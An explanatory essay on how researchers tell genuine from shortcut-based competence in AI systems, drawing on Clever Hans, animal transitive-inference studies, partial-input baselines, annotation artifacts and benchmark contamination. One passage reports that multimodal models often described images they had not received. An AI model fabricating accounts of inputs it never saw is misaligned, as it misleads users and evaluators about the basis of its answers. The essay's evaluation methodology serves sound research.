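# Distinguishing genuine from spurious competence in AI systems on narrow tasks

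## What it means to be right for the right reason

An AI system can answer a question correctly because it makes the inference the question calls for, or because some other cue reveals the answer. The difference matters most on narrow inference tasks, which test one kind of conclusion from given information, such as whether one sentence follows from another. People who run these tests usually want to know how a system will do on problems it hasn't been tested on. A high score is a poor guide to that if the system relied on an accidental feature of the test. Psychologists who study animals have worked on the same problem for over a century, and AI researchers have borrowed their methods and much of their vocabulary. The case both fields cite most often is that of a horse named Clever Hans.

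### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting a horse named Hans in a Berlin courtyard, free of charge. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. Asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine times, then ten, for 9/10. He appeared to read German, tell the time, work out dates and pick the wrong note out of a chord. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made simple fraud seem unlikely.

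That September, a group of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers signal to animals, examined the horse to find out whether anyone was helping him on purpose. They found no tricks, and no unintentional signs of the kinds that trainers knew. They left open whether Hans could think and recommended further study. Carl Stumpf, a Berlin psychologist in the group, wrote in his introduction to Pfungst (1911), *Clever Hans*, that many people drew an unwarranted conclusion from these findings. Later accounts often say that the group certified that Hans could think.

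Stumpf's co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments that followed, in October and November. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them, placed so that no person present could see the number. Hans tapped correctly on 8% of 49 trials, against 98% of 42 trials on which the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right, against 29 out of 31 when the men knew both numbers. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so a tired or stubborn horse could not explain the gap. These results ruled out reading and arithmetic but did not show what Hans was using instead.

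Von Osten thought that the horse could hear him silently asking himself the question. Pfungst found that he could leave the question out and still get the number he had in mind. AI researchers would now call this a partial-input test, in which the tester withholds information that the intended inference needs, so that success shows there is another way to reach the answer. The result also showed that whatever Hans was picking up reached him while he was tapping.

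It was harder to tell whether Hans relied on sight. At von Osten's suggestion, the investigators tried a slate in front of the questioner's face, with mixed results. Small blinders on the horse were little better, because Hans strained to see round them. In 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner, and he got 72% of those right. Counting them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, leads to the conclusion that Hans needed no visual signal. Blinders fifteen centimetres square settled the question, because Hans was right on 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner and on 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort did not cause the difference.

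Pfungst traced the signal to the questioner's head. People bent forward very slightly after posing a problem, which started the horse's tapping, and jerked their heads up a tiny amount when the count was right, which stopped it. They didn't know they were doing this. A questioner who made the same movements deliberately could get any answer he wanted.

### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system does on a test, usually measured as its share of correct answers. Competence is the ability the test is supposed to measure. The intended capability is the competence that the test's makers had in mind, which for Hans's audience was arithmetic. The head movement was a cue, a feature of a test item that makes the right answer predictable without the intended inference. Hans was taking a shortcut, a way of answering that relies on cues and fails where they are absent or misleading.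 Pfungst's trials were control experiments, changed versions of a test on which the intended capability and a rival explanation predict different results.

Psychologists also speak of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. They judge it partly by checking whether scores relate to other measures as a theory of the ability predicts. These predicted relations form what is called a nomological network.

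Thousands of spectators watched Hans answer correctly, but they learned no more about how he did it from the thousandth right answer than from the tenth. Two rules that give the same answer to every item on a test earn the same score, so even a high score can't show which rule was used, and neither can adding more items on which the rules agree.

### A worked example

Transitive inference is the step from "A is greater than B" and "B is greater than C" to "A is greater than C". A psychologist can test it without words by showing an animal two shapes at a time and rewarding it for picking the right one. Training covers four pairs equally often: A is correct over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E. The psychologist then tests the animal on the six pairs it has never seen.

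Suppose a learner has memorised the four training pairs but does not represent an order among the items. Given a new pair, it picks the item that has won the larger share of the trials it appeared in. A has won all of its trials and E has won none. B, C and D have each won half, since each one beats the item after it and loses to the item before it.

| New pair | Share of past trials won | Choice by share of wins | Choice by transitive inference |
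|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 100% and 50% | A | A |
| A or D | 100% and 50% | A | A |
| A or E | 100% and 0% | A | A |
| B or E | 50% and 0% | B | B |
| C or E | 50% and 0% | C | C |
| B or D | 50% and 50% | either, at random | B |

The learner gets five pairs right and guesses at random on the last, for an expected score of 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. To do this, it must compare items by their share of wins. If it used the number of wins, A, B, C and D would all tie, because A appears in only one training pair, and the expected score would drop to 75%. An examiner with a pass mark of 90% would credit this learner with an inference that it never makes. Only B against D separates the two explanations. The training pairs don't help, because the learner can answer them from memory. In AI research, the corresponding worry is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training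 data.

Honey bees behave in this test much as the win-share rule predicts. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength after training*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) taught bees four overlapping pairs of odours and found no preference between B and D, whatever the order of training. Rats, pigeons and monkeys do choose B, according to *Transitive inference in animals* (Allen, 2006), a philosopher's review of the debate. Allen quotes a 1997 study of rats that described the choice as "unambiguous evidence for transitive inference".

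### Other ways to choose B

One difficulty is that B and D may not have equal histories after all. An animal that is free to choose soon learns that A is always rewarded, and stops choosing B over it. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* points out that the animal may therefore make fewer unrewarded choices of B than of D. Giurfa and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the bees in small tubes and delivering the sugar themselves, so that the bees' choices could not affect how often each odour came with a reward.

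Another rival explanation is value transfer, in which an item gains some of the value of the rewarded item beside it. B appears next to A, which is always rewarded, while D appears next to C, which is rewarded only half the time. Allen describes a test of this in pigeons. The experimenters taught them two unconnected pairs, A over B and C over D, rewarding every choice of A but only half the choices of C. The training did not rank B above D, yet the pigeons still tended to choose B. Allen also reports that a simple artificial neural network, trained only to correct its errors, came to choose B over D without any component built to hold the order of the list.

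A longer list is one way to test for value transfer. With seven items, the experimenter can compare C with E, whose neighbours have equal reward records. A defender of value transfer can still reply that value passes from A to B and then to C, though Allen thinks repeating this move soon makes it implausible. A stronger control gives the lower-ranked item the better reward history. Olga Lazareva and Edward Wasserman gave pigeons hundreds of extra trials of D over E, which should make D more attractive. When the choice was between B and D, the associative models they simulated fell to chance or favoured D, but the pigeons kept choosing B.

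*Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar test on three monkeys and 33 students. Both groups first saw only the last pair of a seven-item list, in which F was the correct choice over G. The monkeys, which were experienced at such tasks, chose F less than half the time when it was first paired with a new item. The students chose it about 80% of the time, then corrected themselves within a few trials. Students can certainly make transitive inferences, so a few early errors on a control like this one are weak evidence that the ability is missing.

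Researchers have argued for decades about whether reward alone can explain transitive inference. *Reinforcement accounts for transitive inference performance* (1995) presented a model based only on reward that fitted every transitive inference result published up to then. In *Reward associations do not explain transitive inference performance in monkeys* (2019), Jensen, Alkan and colleagues arranged the rewards to favour the wrong choices, and the monkeys still learned to follow the order.

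### The same test on a language model

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied these methods to GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 language model. In one experiment, the prompt listed the adjacent pairs of a seven-item list and asked about every possible pair. The model averaged 97% when the items were animal names in true order of size, 92% when they were random strings of characters, and 78% when the animals were in reverse order. Knowledge of the animals' real sizes helped the model in the first case and hindered it in the last.

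Those averages are less impressive than they seem. A learner that memorised the six listed pairs and judged the rest by each item's share of wins would average 86% over all 21 pairs, if each counts equally, only six points below the model's 92%. Rane and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with the distance between two items, as it does in people and monkeys. This does not help decide the matter, because the simple network in Allen's review is reported to show the same effect.

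Their other experiment followed the animal procedure. GPT-4o was shown two words at a time, chose one, and was told only whether the choice was correct. It learned each pair within three to five trials. On new pairs from the middle of the list it scored 40%, roughly chance. Rane and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a general ability for transitive inference. That may go too far, because nothing in such a task indicates that the words form an order. Allen makes the same point about animals, noting that after training A over B, B over C and C over D, the experimenter could just as well train D over A. The model may have been able to reason from an order without inferring that there was one. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and its scores are now only of historical interest.

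### How much a result counts

All these controls follow one rule, which a ratio expresses:

likelihood ratio = P(result, given the competence) ÷ P(result, given the rival explanation)

A result supports competence to the extent that it is more probable under competence than under the rival explanation. If the ratio of these two probabilities is 1, the result is no evidence either way. The odds of competence after the result are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio.

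Suppose an animal that grasps the order chooses correctly 90% of the time, allowing for slips, while one that goes by the share of wins does equally well on A against E but picks at random on B against D. Trials of A against E then can't distinguish the two animals, because the likelihood ratio is 1 however many trials are run. On B against D, nine correct choices in ten favour competence by a ratio of about 40 to 1, while five in ten favour the share-of-wins explanation by about 165 to 1.

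The ratio always compares the competence with a particular rival. Those nine choices count heavily against the win-share rule but hardly at all against value transfer, which also predicts B, and they provide no evidence about a rival that nobody has thought of. The numerator also has to allow for a competent system failing for unrelated reasons, a possibility that Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have examined in language models. If such failures are likely, a low score is weaker evidence against the competence than it first appears.

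The choice of control depends on which rival explanation is plausible. If the model may be relying on a cue in the wording, researchers can withhold part of the question or write a contrast pair, which is two nearly identical items with different right answers. If contamination is plausible, they can write new problems. They can also read the reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards its answer), examine the computation inside the model, or train it further and see what changes. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good outputs, which in this field are mostly answers that a program can check. When training on one kind of task improves performance on another, researchers call it transfer.

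Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, gathered much of this advice into six principles for a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, and for an essay based on it, Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*:

1. Be aware of one's own habit of reading human qualities into animals and machines.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including one's own, and design controls for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour.
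3. Vary the test items, to see whether success survives.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind the performance.
5. Keep performance and competence apart, since unrelated demands can hide an ability.
6. Study the errors, and welcome negative results.

Mitchell thinks the second principle is perhaps the most important, and that AI researchers largely ignore it. Her example of how to apply it comes from research on babies. In 2007 a team reported that infants preferred to reach for a puppet that had helped a climber up a hill over one that had pushed it down. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climber bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that infants chose whichever puppet appeared in the scenes with bouncing. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the second team's scenes may have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across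 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

### Three meanings of "genuine"

People who argue about whether a competence is genuine often use "genuine" in different senses. They may mean that the system uses the intended method, that it succeeds across the whole range of problems the capability should cover, or that it works with humanlike concepts. A system can meet any one of these standards without meeting the others.

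A system can give right answers without using the intended method. Rane and colleagues describe a 1967 study in which chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample, and were right more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they weren't matching anything, and had instead learned 17 separate rules about what to choose in which display. A table of the right answer to every pair on a five-item list would cover the whole range, also without any inference. A system that stores an ordered list and reads its answers off it does use the intended method, but, as Allen observes, there will almost certainly be a limit to the length of list it can hold.

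Testing on a wider range of cases usually exposes shortcuts. The win-share rule scores 92% on the new pairs from a five-item list and 80% on those from a seven-item list. Allen cites field research on baboons, whose troops may have 80 members ranked in a single order, which makes 3,160 possible pairs. A baboon that had seen only neighbours in rank compete, and judged by share of wins, would be right on about 53% of the other pairs.

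Whether a model uses humanlike concepts is a further question. Mitchell describes a puzzle about coloured grids, which models receive as arrays of numbers, with one number for each colour. People saw it as a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes. Google's Gemini produced a rule about the numerical values of the colour codes that fitted all the worked examples. Nobody who saw only the colours could have come up with that rule. Such a rule may work well enough in a given test, but a person who assumes that the model relies on shapes will predict its mistakes badly.

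### What it is to have a capability

Philosophers disagree about which of these standards a capability has to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes two entrenched camps. One holds that success on tasks that seem to need thought is enough to show that a model has the capacity, while the other holds that no amount of success is enough, because the model achieves it in the wrong way.

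In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin argue, roughly, that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it tried. Much of the paper is about what "trying" could mean for a machine. On this view the method does not matter in itself. Hans still lacks the capability to do arithmetic, because he does not succeed reliably unless he can see a questioner who knows the answer. The table of answers has the capability for five items but not for six.

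Yetman gives more weight to a model's internal states. He asks whether any of them carry information about some feature of the problem, and whether using that information makes the model's behaviour robust, meaning insensitive to minor changes in conditions, including changes that never occur. He argues that this is true of language models in at least some cases, and that memorisation and look-up cannot explain everything they do. Robustness in his sense is different from success. For example, someone who always holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, even though they will get lost every time.

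The remaining dispute is whether a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually works, can count as competence. Many animal psychologists follow Morgan's canon, which says not to credit an animal with a higher faculty when a lower one would explain its behavior. The canon is a claim about the starting odds, before the likelihood ratio is applied. Allen asks why an associative explanation should be preferred merely because it is available, and he doubts that it excludes the alternative. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, could still learn the separate pairs but lost the preference for B over D. Healthy rats therefore seem to have both systems, and Allen answers the question "reasoning or conditioned associations?" with "perhaps 'Both'".

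Animal researchers also use the word "functional" to describe a behaviour without making a claim about the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats, for example, bring injured prey to pups that are too young to hunt, and do so less often as the pups grow. Researchers call this "functional" teaching because they don't know whether the adults have any idea of what a pup knows. Rane and colleagues recommend the same label for language models that pass a behavioural test while the mechanism is still unknown. For some purposes the label may be enough. If B is never paired with D, a learner that chooses by share of wins will never make a mistake on a new pair, and calling its rule a competence does no harm until the list gets longer.

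## Withholding the information that the task needs

Hans tapped out the right number even when Pfungst left out the question. Researchers can run a similar check on a language model by removing the information the answer should depend on, such as the picture a question is about, and counting how many answers are still right. On several widely used tests, more than half of the answers remain correct.

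### How cues get into a test

Some cues come from the world itself. Cows usually stand on grass, so a system can label most photographs of cows correctly by detecting grass. Other cues come from the way people collect data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

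People who have to write hundreds of questions fall back on a few habits, which add further cues to the answers. Computer-generated questions contain such cues too. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, found them in two tests of visual understanding whose questions follow fixed templates. In VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In the CV-Bench questions that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that offer them, and a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that offer one.

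Training then favours these cues, because it adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels, and any feature that predicts the labels can produce that match. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could use at least three features to tell them apart: shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once location no longer predicted the answer.

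The standard practice of testing on a randomly held-out part of the dataset would not have exposed the problem, because that part has the same layout as the training data. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. The network's design can make a difference. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

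### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the partial-input test in four steps:

1. Decide which part of each item to keep.
2. Cut every training item and every test item down to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the cut-down training items.
4. Measure its accuracy on the cut-down test items.

Researchers often call the resulting model "blind", whether or not the missing part is a picture. Its accuracy means little until they compare it with chance, which is 25% for four equally likely options, and with the score from always giving the most common answer. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested one dataset with two possible answers on which their blind model was right 85.3% of the time. Always giving the most common answer also scored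 85.3%, so the model had found no cue, though a comparison with 50% chance alone would have suggested that it had.

With large language models, testers often skip the training and give the model the cut-down question directly. This is quicker but can miss cues that a trained model would find.

### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

The method is best known for its use on tests of natural language inference, in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (labelled "neutral"). For SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs that Stanford researchers published in 2015, crowd workers read a photograph's caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so a system that sees only the hypothesis should score about 34%, the same as one that always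 gives the most common label.

Two teams showed in 2018 that a classifier given only the hypothesis could do far better than always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words. It correctly labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied texts, where always choosing the most common label would have scored 35%. Poliak and colleagues trained a neural network on hypotheses alone and got 69% on SNLI. Their network did better than the most common label on six of their ten datasets. On one of the six it scored 86.6%, while the best published result, from a system given both sentences, was 80.6%.

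Some single words nearly settle the label. Poliak and colleagues measured this as the share of a word's appearances that fall under one label:

| Word in the hypothesis | Usual label | Share with that label | Appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | contradiction | 100% | 52 |
| sleeping | contradiction | 88% | 108 |
| cat | contradiction | 84% | 49 |
| tall | neutral | 93% | 44 |
| because | neutral | 83% | 23 |
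| instrument | entailment | 90% | 20 |

The words reflect how workers wrote the sentences. Most captions describe someone doing something, and the quickest way to contradict them is to write that the person is asleep or that nobody is there. Many of the photographs show dogs, so workers contradicted those captions by writing about cats. To write a neutral sentence, workers added a detail or a reason that the caption did not mention. To write an entailed one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". The instructions may have taught them some of this. The SNLI guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence for a caption about two dogs running through a field. Gururangan and colleagues found both "animal" and "outdoors" among the words most typical of entailment.

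None of these words is common, so a classifier has to combine many weak cues to reach 67%. Length is one such cue, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Poliak and colleagues found that grammaticality was a cue in a dataset whose hypotheses came from a program that swapped words for possible paraphrases. Bad swaps often produced ungrammatical sentences. Of 50 hypotheses that their model correctly labelled as not entailed, 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 correctly labelled as entailed.

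Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test items into "easy" ones, which their blind classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. They tested three leading systems, which saw both sentences, on each group. The best scored 93.4% on the easy items of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. The drop fits that conclusion, but a system that used only the classifier's cues would have failed on all the hard items, so the best system must also have used something else.

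Later test-makers tried to remove the cues. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset built in three rounds. In the second round, a model given only the hypothesis scored 42.6%, much less than on SNLI, but RoBERTa, a leading language model of the time, scored only 43.3% with both sentences. A low hypothesis-only score is therefore no use on its own, because if models given both sentences do no better, the test gives no evidence that they can make the inference. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models to check datasets, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) also uses one to make another model less dependent on such cues.

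### Predicting answers from word counts

In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) asked whether tests made for large language models had the same weakness. They discarded most of each question's structure, reducing it to little more than a count of single words and adjacent pairs. Their classifiers used logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability. Such a classifier can't follow an argument, so any accuracy above chance comes from surface features.

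They applied this to 19 multiple-choice tests of, among other things, legal, causal, moral and spatial reasoning. The tests had between two and seven options, so raw accuracy would not have been comparable. They used Cohen's kappa instead:

κ = (observed accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) ÷ (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 at chance and 1 when every answer is right. With two equally common answers, 60% accuracy gives a kappa of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6. The 67% accuracy that a word-counting classifier reached on SNLI corresponds to a kappa of about 0.5. Nine of the 19 tests had a kappa above 0.2, the level Pacchiardi and colleagues treated as a small but detectable effect. Two of those nine, on corporate lobbying and spatial inference, were above 0.6.

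Pacchiardi and colleagues also had results for 44 language models. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the questions that the simple classifiers got right, though the statistical evidence was only moderate. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern would also appear if those questions were easier, so it doesn't establish that the models used the cues.

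### Withholding the picture

The most striking recent results come from questions about images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of the time the questions from six well-known visual tests, without the images or videos and without mentioning that anything was missing. They define a "mirage score" for each model and test:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

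On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. The figure ranged from 60% to 99% across tests, with medical tests at the upper end. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

The ratio overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On VQA-RAD, a medical test made up of yes-or-no questions, a model that got 80% right with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 63%. The table below uses counts that Asadi and colleagues give for GPT-5.1 on three of the other tests. The last column subtracts chance from both accuracies before dividing, taking chance as 20% for the first two tests, which have five options per question, and 25% for the third, which has four.

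| Test | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Score after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |

Even after this correction, GPT-5.1 could get about half of its above-chance accuracy from the text. The result for Gemini 3 Pro is less clear. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them, but in their own results Gemini 3 Pro scored 32% on MicroVQA without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points.

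The wording of the request also matters. The models often described images they had not received, and did so more than 60% of the time on average on a separate set of such questions. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. They suggest that a model acting as if it has an image uses hidden patterns in the questions that it does not use when guessing, but they did not examine the mechanism. A test-maker who screens questions by asking a model to guess will keep some that the model can answer without the image.

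Asadi and colleagues propose to repair a test by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed about three quarters of the questions in each test. Lucky guesses account for much of this, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions, even if the questions were sound. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. The filter had probably kept questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues warn against reading the new scores as absolute measures, and they do not claim that models never use images.

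They also fine-tuned a text-only language model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large test about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading models that were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out a year before the test, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

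### Training on the test set

An untrained blind model can use only the information it already has. That may include the rough height of a refrigerator, but not the fact that the count in one particular test is usually 2, which someone can find only by comparing many questions with their answers.

Many visual tests have no training questions, so the method that Brown and colleagues first described in November 2025 uses the test itself for training. They split the test into five parts, fine-tune a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and right answers of four parts, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so the model answering each question has never trained on that question's answer. They then subtract the score of the same model without fine-tuning. The difference measures how much a model can learn from the test's own patterns, apart from its prior knowledge.

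| Test | Blind, untrained | Blind, trained on the other parts | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

For multiple-choice questions, the scores are the average probability the model gave to the right option. For questions with a numerical answer, they reflect how close the model came to the correct number.

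MMStar's makers chose its questions to require vision, and the untrained model scored about 25% on them, which is chance. It also scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench, so the two would get similar scores on an ordinary blind test. Training raised the score by 5.4 points on MMStar but by 13.6 points on those VSI-Bench questions.

MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, is the reverse case. Qwen2-7B learned almost nothing from its questions, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues infer that GPT-4o mostly used what it already knew about the subjects. Qwen2-7B's gain was slightly negative under their scoring method and 5.4 points when counting right answers, which is still far below the gains on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench.

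Models don't normally train on the test's answers, so these gains measure flaws in the test, not what any real model has done. But a model can learn the same patterns from training questions made with the same templates. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 such questions about other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points when it was given the videos and by 18.8 points when it wasn't, so most of the improvement may have had nothing to do with vision.

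They also tried to repair VSI-Bench by using hand-written filters to remove the 54% of questions that were easiest to predict from answer statistics. The fine-tuned model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with them fell only from 57.1 to 48.7. The advantage of seeing the videos grew from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4, which indicates that the increase came from the choice of questions removed and not just from shortening the test.

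### What a blind success shows

When a blind model beats both baselines, it can get some answers right without making the intended inference. It may be using a quirk of the dataset, contamination if the test is public, or ordinary knowledge. One of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined has hypotheses stating that something was sentient during an event. Their model correctly accepted this of "experts" and rejected it of "the campaign", without seeing the sentence that described the event. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different kind of bias, since a reader who understands English also knows that campaigns aren't sentient. Whether using such knowledge counts as a shortcut depends on the intended capability. It can be acceptable in a test of general understanding, but not in a test of whether a model is looking at an image.

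Sometimes the flaw is in the answers that a test counts as correct. In some tests, a model reads the step-by-step record of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines rules that ignore what happened in the run and choose a step only by its position, such as always naming the last one. These rules can score very well. In one set of failed runs, replaying the run could confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of cases. For the rest, the "correct" answer was set by convention, often as the point where the agent gave up. On the failures with a confirmed step, position was almost no help.

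Whether a model that has the full input uses the cue is a separate question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare the situation to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A person who sees only half of each example has to rely on the giveaways, but someone who sees everything may still learn to do the task properly.

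To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 70% with only the hypothesis and 91% with both sentences. They then picked items that a blind or word-counting model had got right, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". Moving the girl from a green field to the Sahara in the premise changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that ignored the premise would give the old label and get every rewritten item wrong.

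The full model was right on 76–90% of the rewritten SNLI items for five of the six possible label changes, but on only 42% when the right label changed from neutral to entailment. On a related dataset it scored about 75%. A word-counting model that saw both sentences scored just 16% and 24% on the two sets, so simple word cues can't explain the result. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that blind baselines are "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but not that it is.

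That conclusion rests on one model and two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and includes models that learn from examples in the prompt. It reports that models with the full input do sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data. To tell whether this happens in a given case, researchers have to change the cue or the evidence and see whether the answer changes with it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge failed agent runs, by moving a cue within the record without moving the actual error.

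### What a blind failure shows

If the blind model does no better than chance, it is tempting to call the test clean. Feng and colleagues built a dataset to show why that does not follow. They added a meaningless code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and chose the words so that together they gave away the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
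|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in the premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in the premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a model that sees only one of the sentences gets no information about the label from its code word. A model that sees both can score 100% by learning nine combinations, without understanding either sentence.

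Real datasets contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave a blind SNLI model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra word was "camera". A person would see no contradiction between the two, but children in front of cameras are usually smiling in the training data.

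A blind model can also fail because it is too weak, or because nobody trained it on the test's patterns. This matters for *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, October 2026), which tests what people infer at a glance from pictures and videos. Models write their own answers, so answer options can't provide clues. The best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, but 6.6% when Guo and colleagues withheld the pictures and videos. It passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three blind attempts. This is strong evidence that the model can't reach 53.6% from the wording and its general knowledge alone. But the blind model wasn't trained on the test's other answers, so the control could have missed patterns like those found in VSI-Bench.

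Withholding the picture also removes any cues in it. The pneumonia classifier would have passed a blind test easily, because without the X-ray it could not have detected the hospital's metal token.

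## Giving the system problems it has not seen

A blind test can fail to detect answers memorised from complete questions in the training data, because the model may not reproduce them when part of the question is missing. To check for this contamination, researchers give the model questions that were not in its training data and measure how far its score falls.

### How recall passes for inference

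In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In one of them, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the solver has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

A model might have memorised the number 624 along with the text, in which case it would fail if the length of the letter changed. If it had memorised the series of multiplications instead, it would handle a longer letter, but not a version in which one friend gets only one letter a week. A model trained on hundreds of problems about weekly habits might also assemble an answer from the most similar ones, which works as long as new problems stay close to old ones. This is hard to distinguish from inference, since a child who has learnt a method at school also uses it on problems that resemble those in the textbook.

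Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, uses the term "task contamination" for cases where a model has learnt the form of a test's questions, not just particular answers. He cites a science test on which GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right, but only 26% of newly generated ones. He takes the gap as a sign of how widespread contamination is, but that follows only if the new questions were no harder than the published ones.

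Developers often delete training documents that share long strings of words with a known test. This removes exact copies but can miss reworded ones. Outsiders usually can't check for this overlap themselves, because most developers don't publish their training data.

### Where new problems come from

The best protection against recall is a set of newly written, unpublished problems that match the old ones in difficulty. Such sets are expensive to produce and are useful only while they remain secret.

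An easier option is to use problems published after the model's training ended. However, nobody has matched these for difficulty, and a problem with a recent date may be an old one with small changes. Fodor reports an estimate, based on comparing results on older and newer tests, that task contamination raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models by about 20 percentage points.

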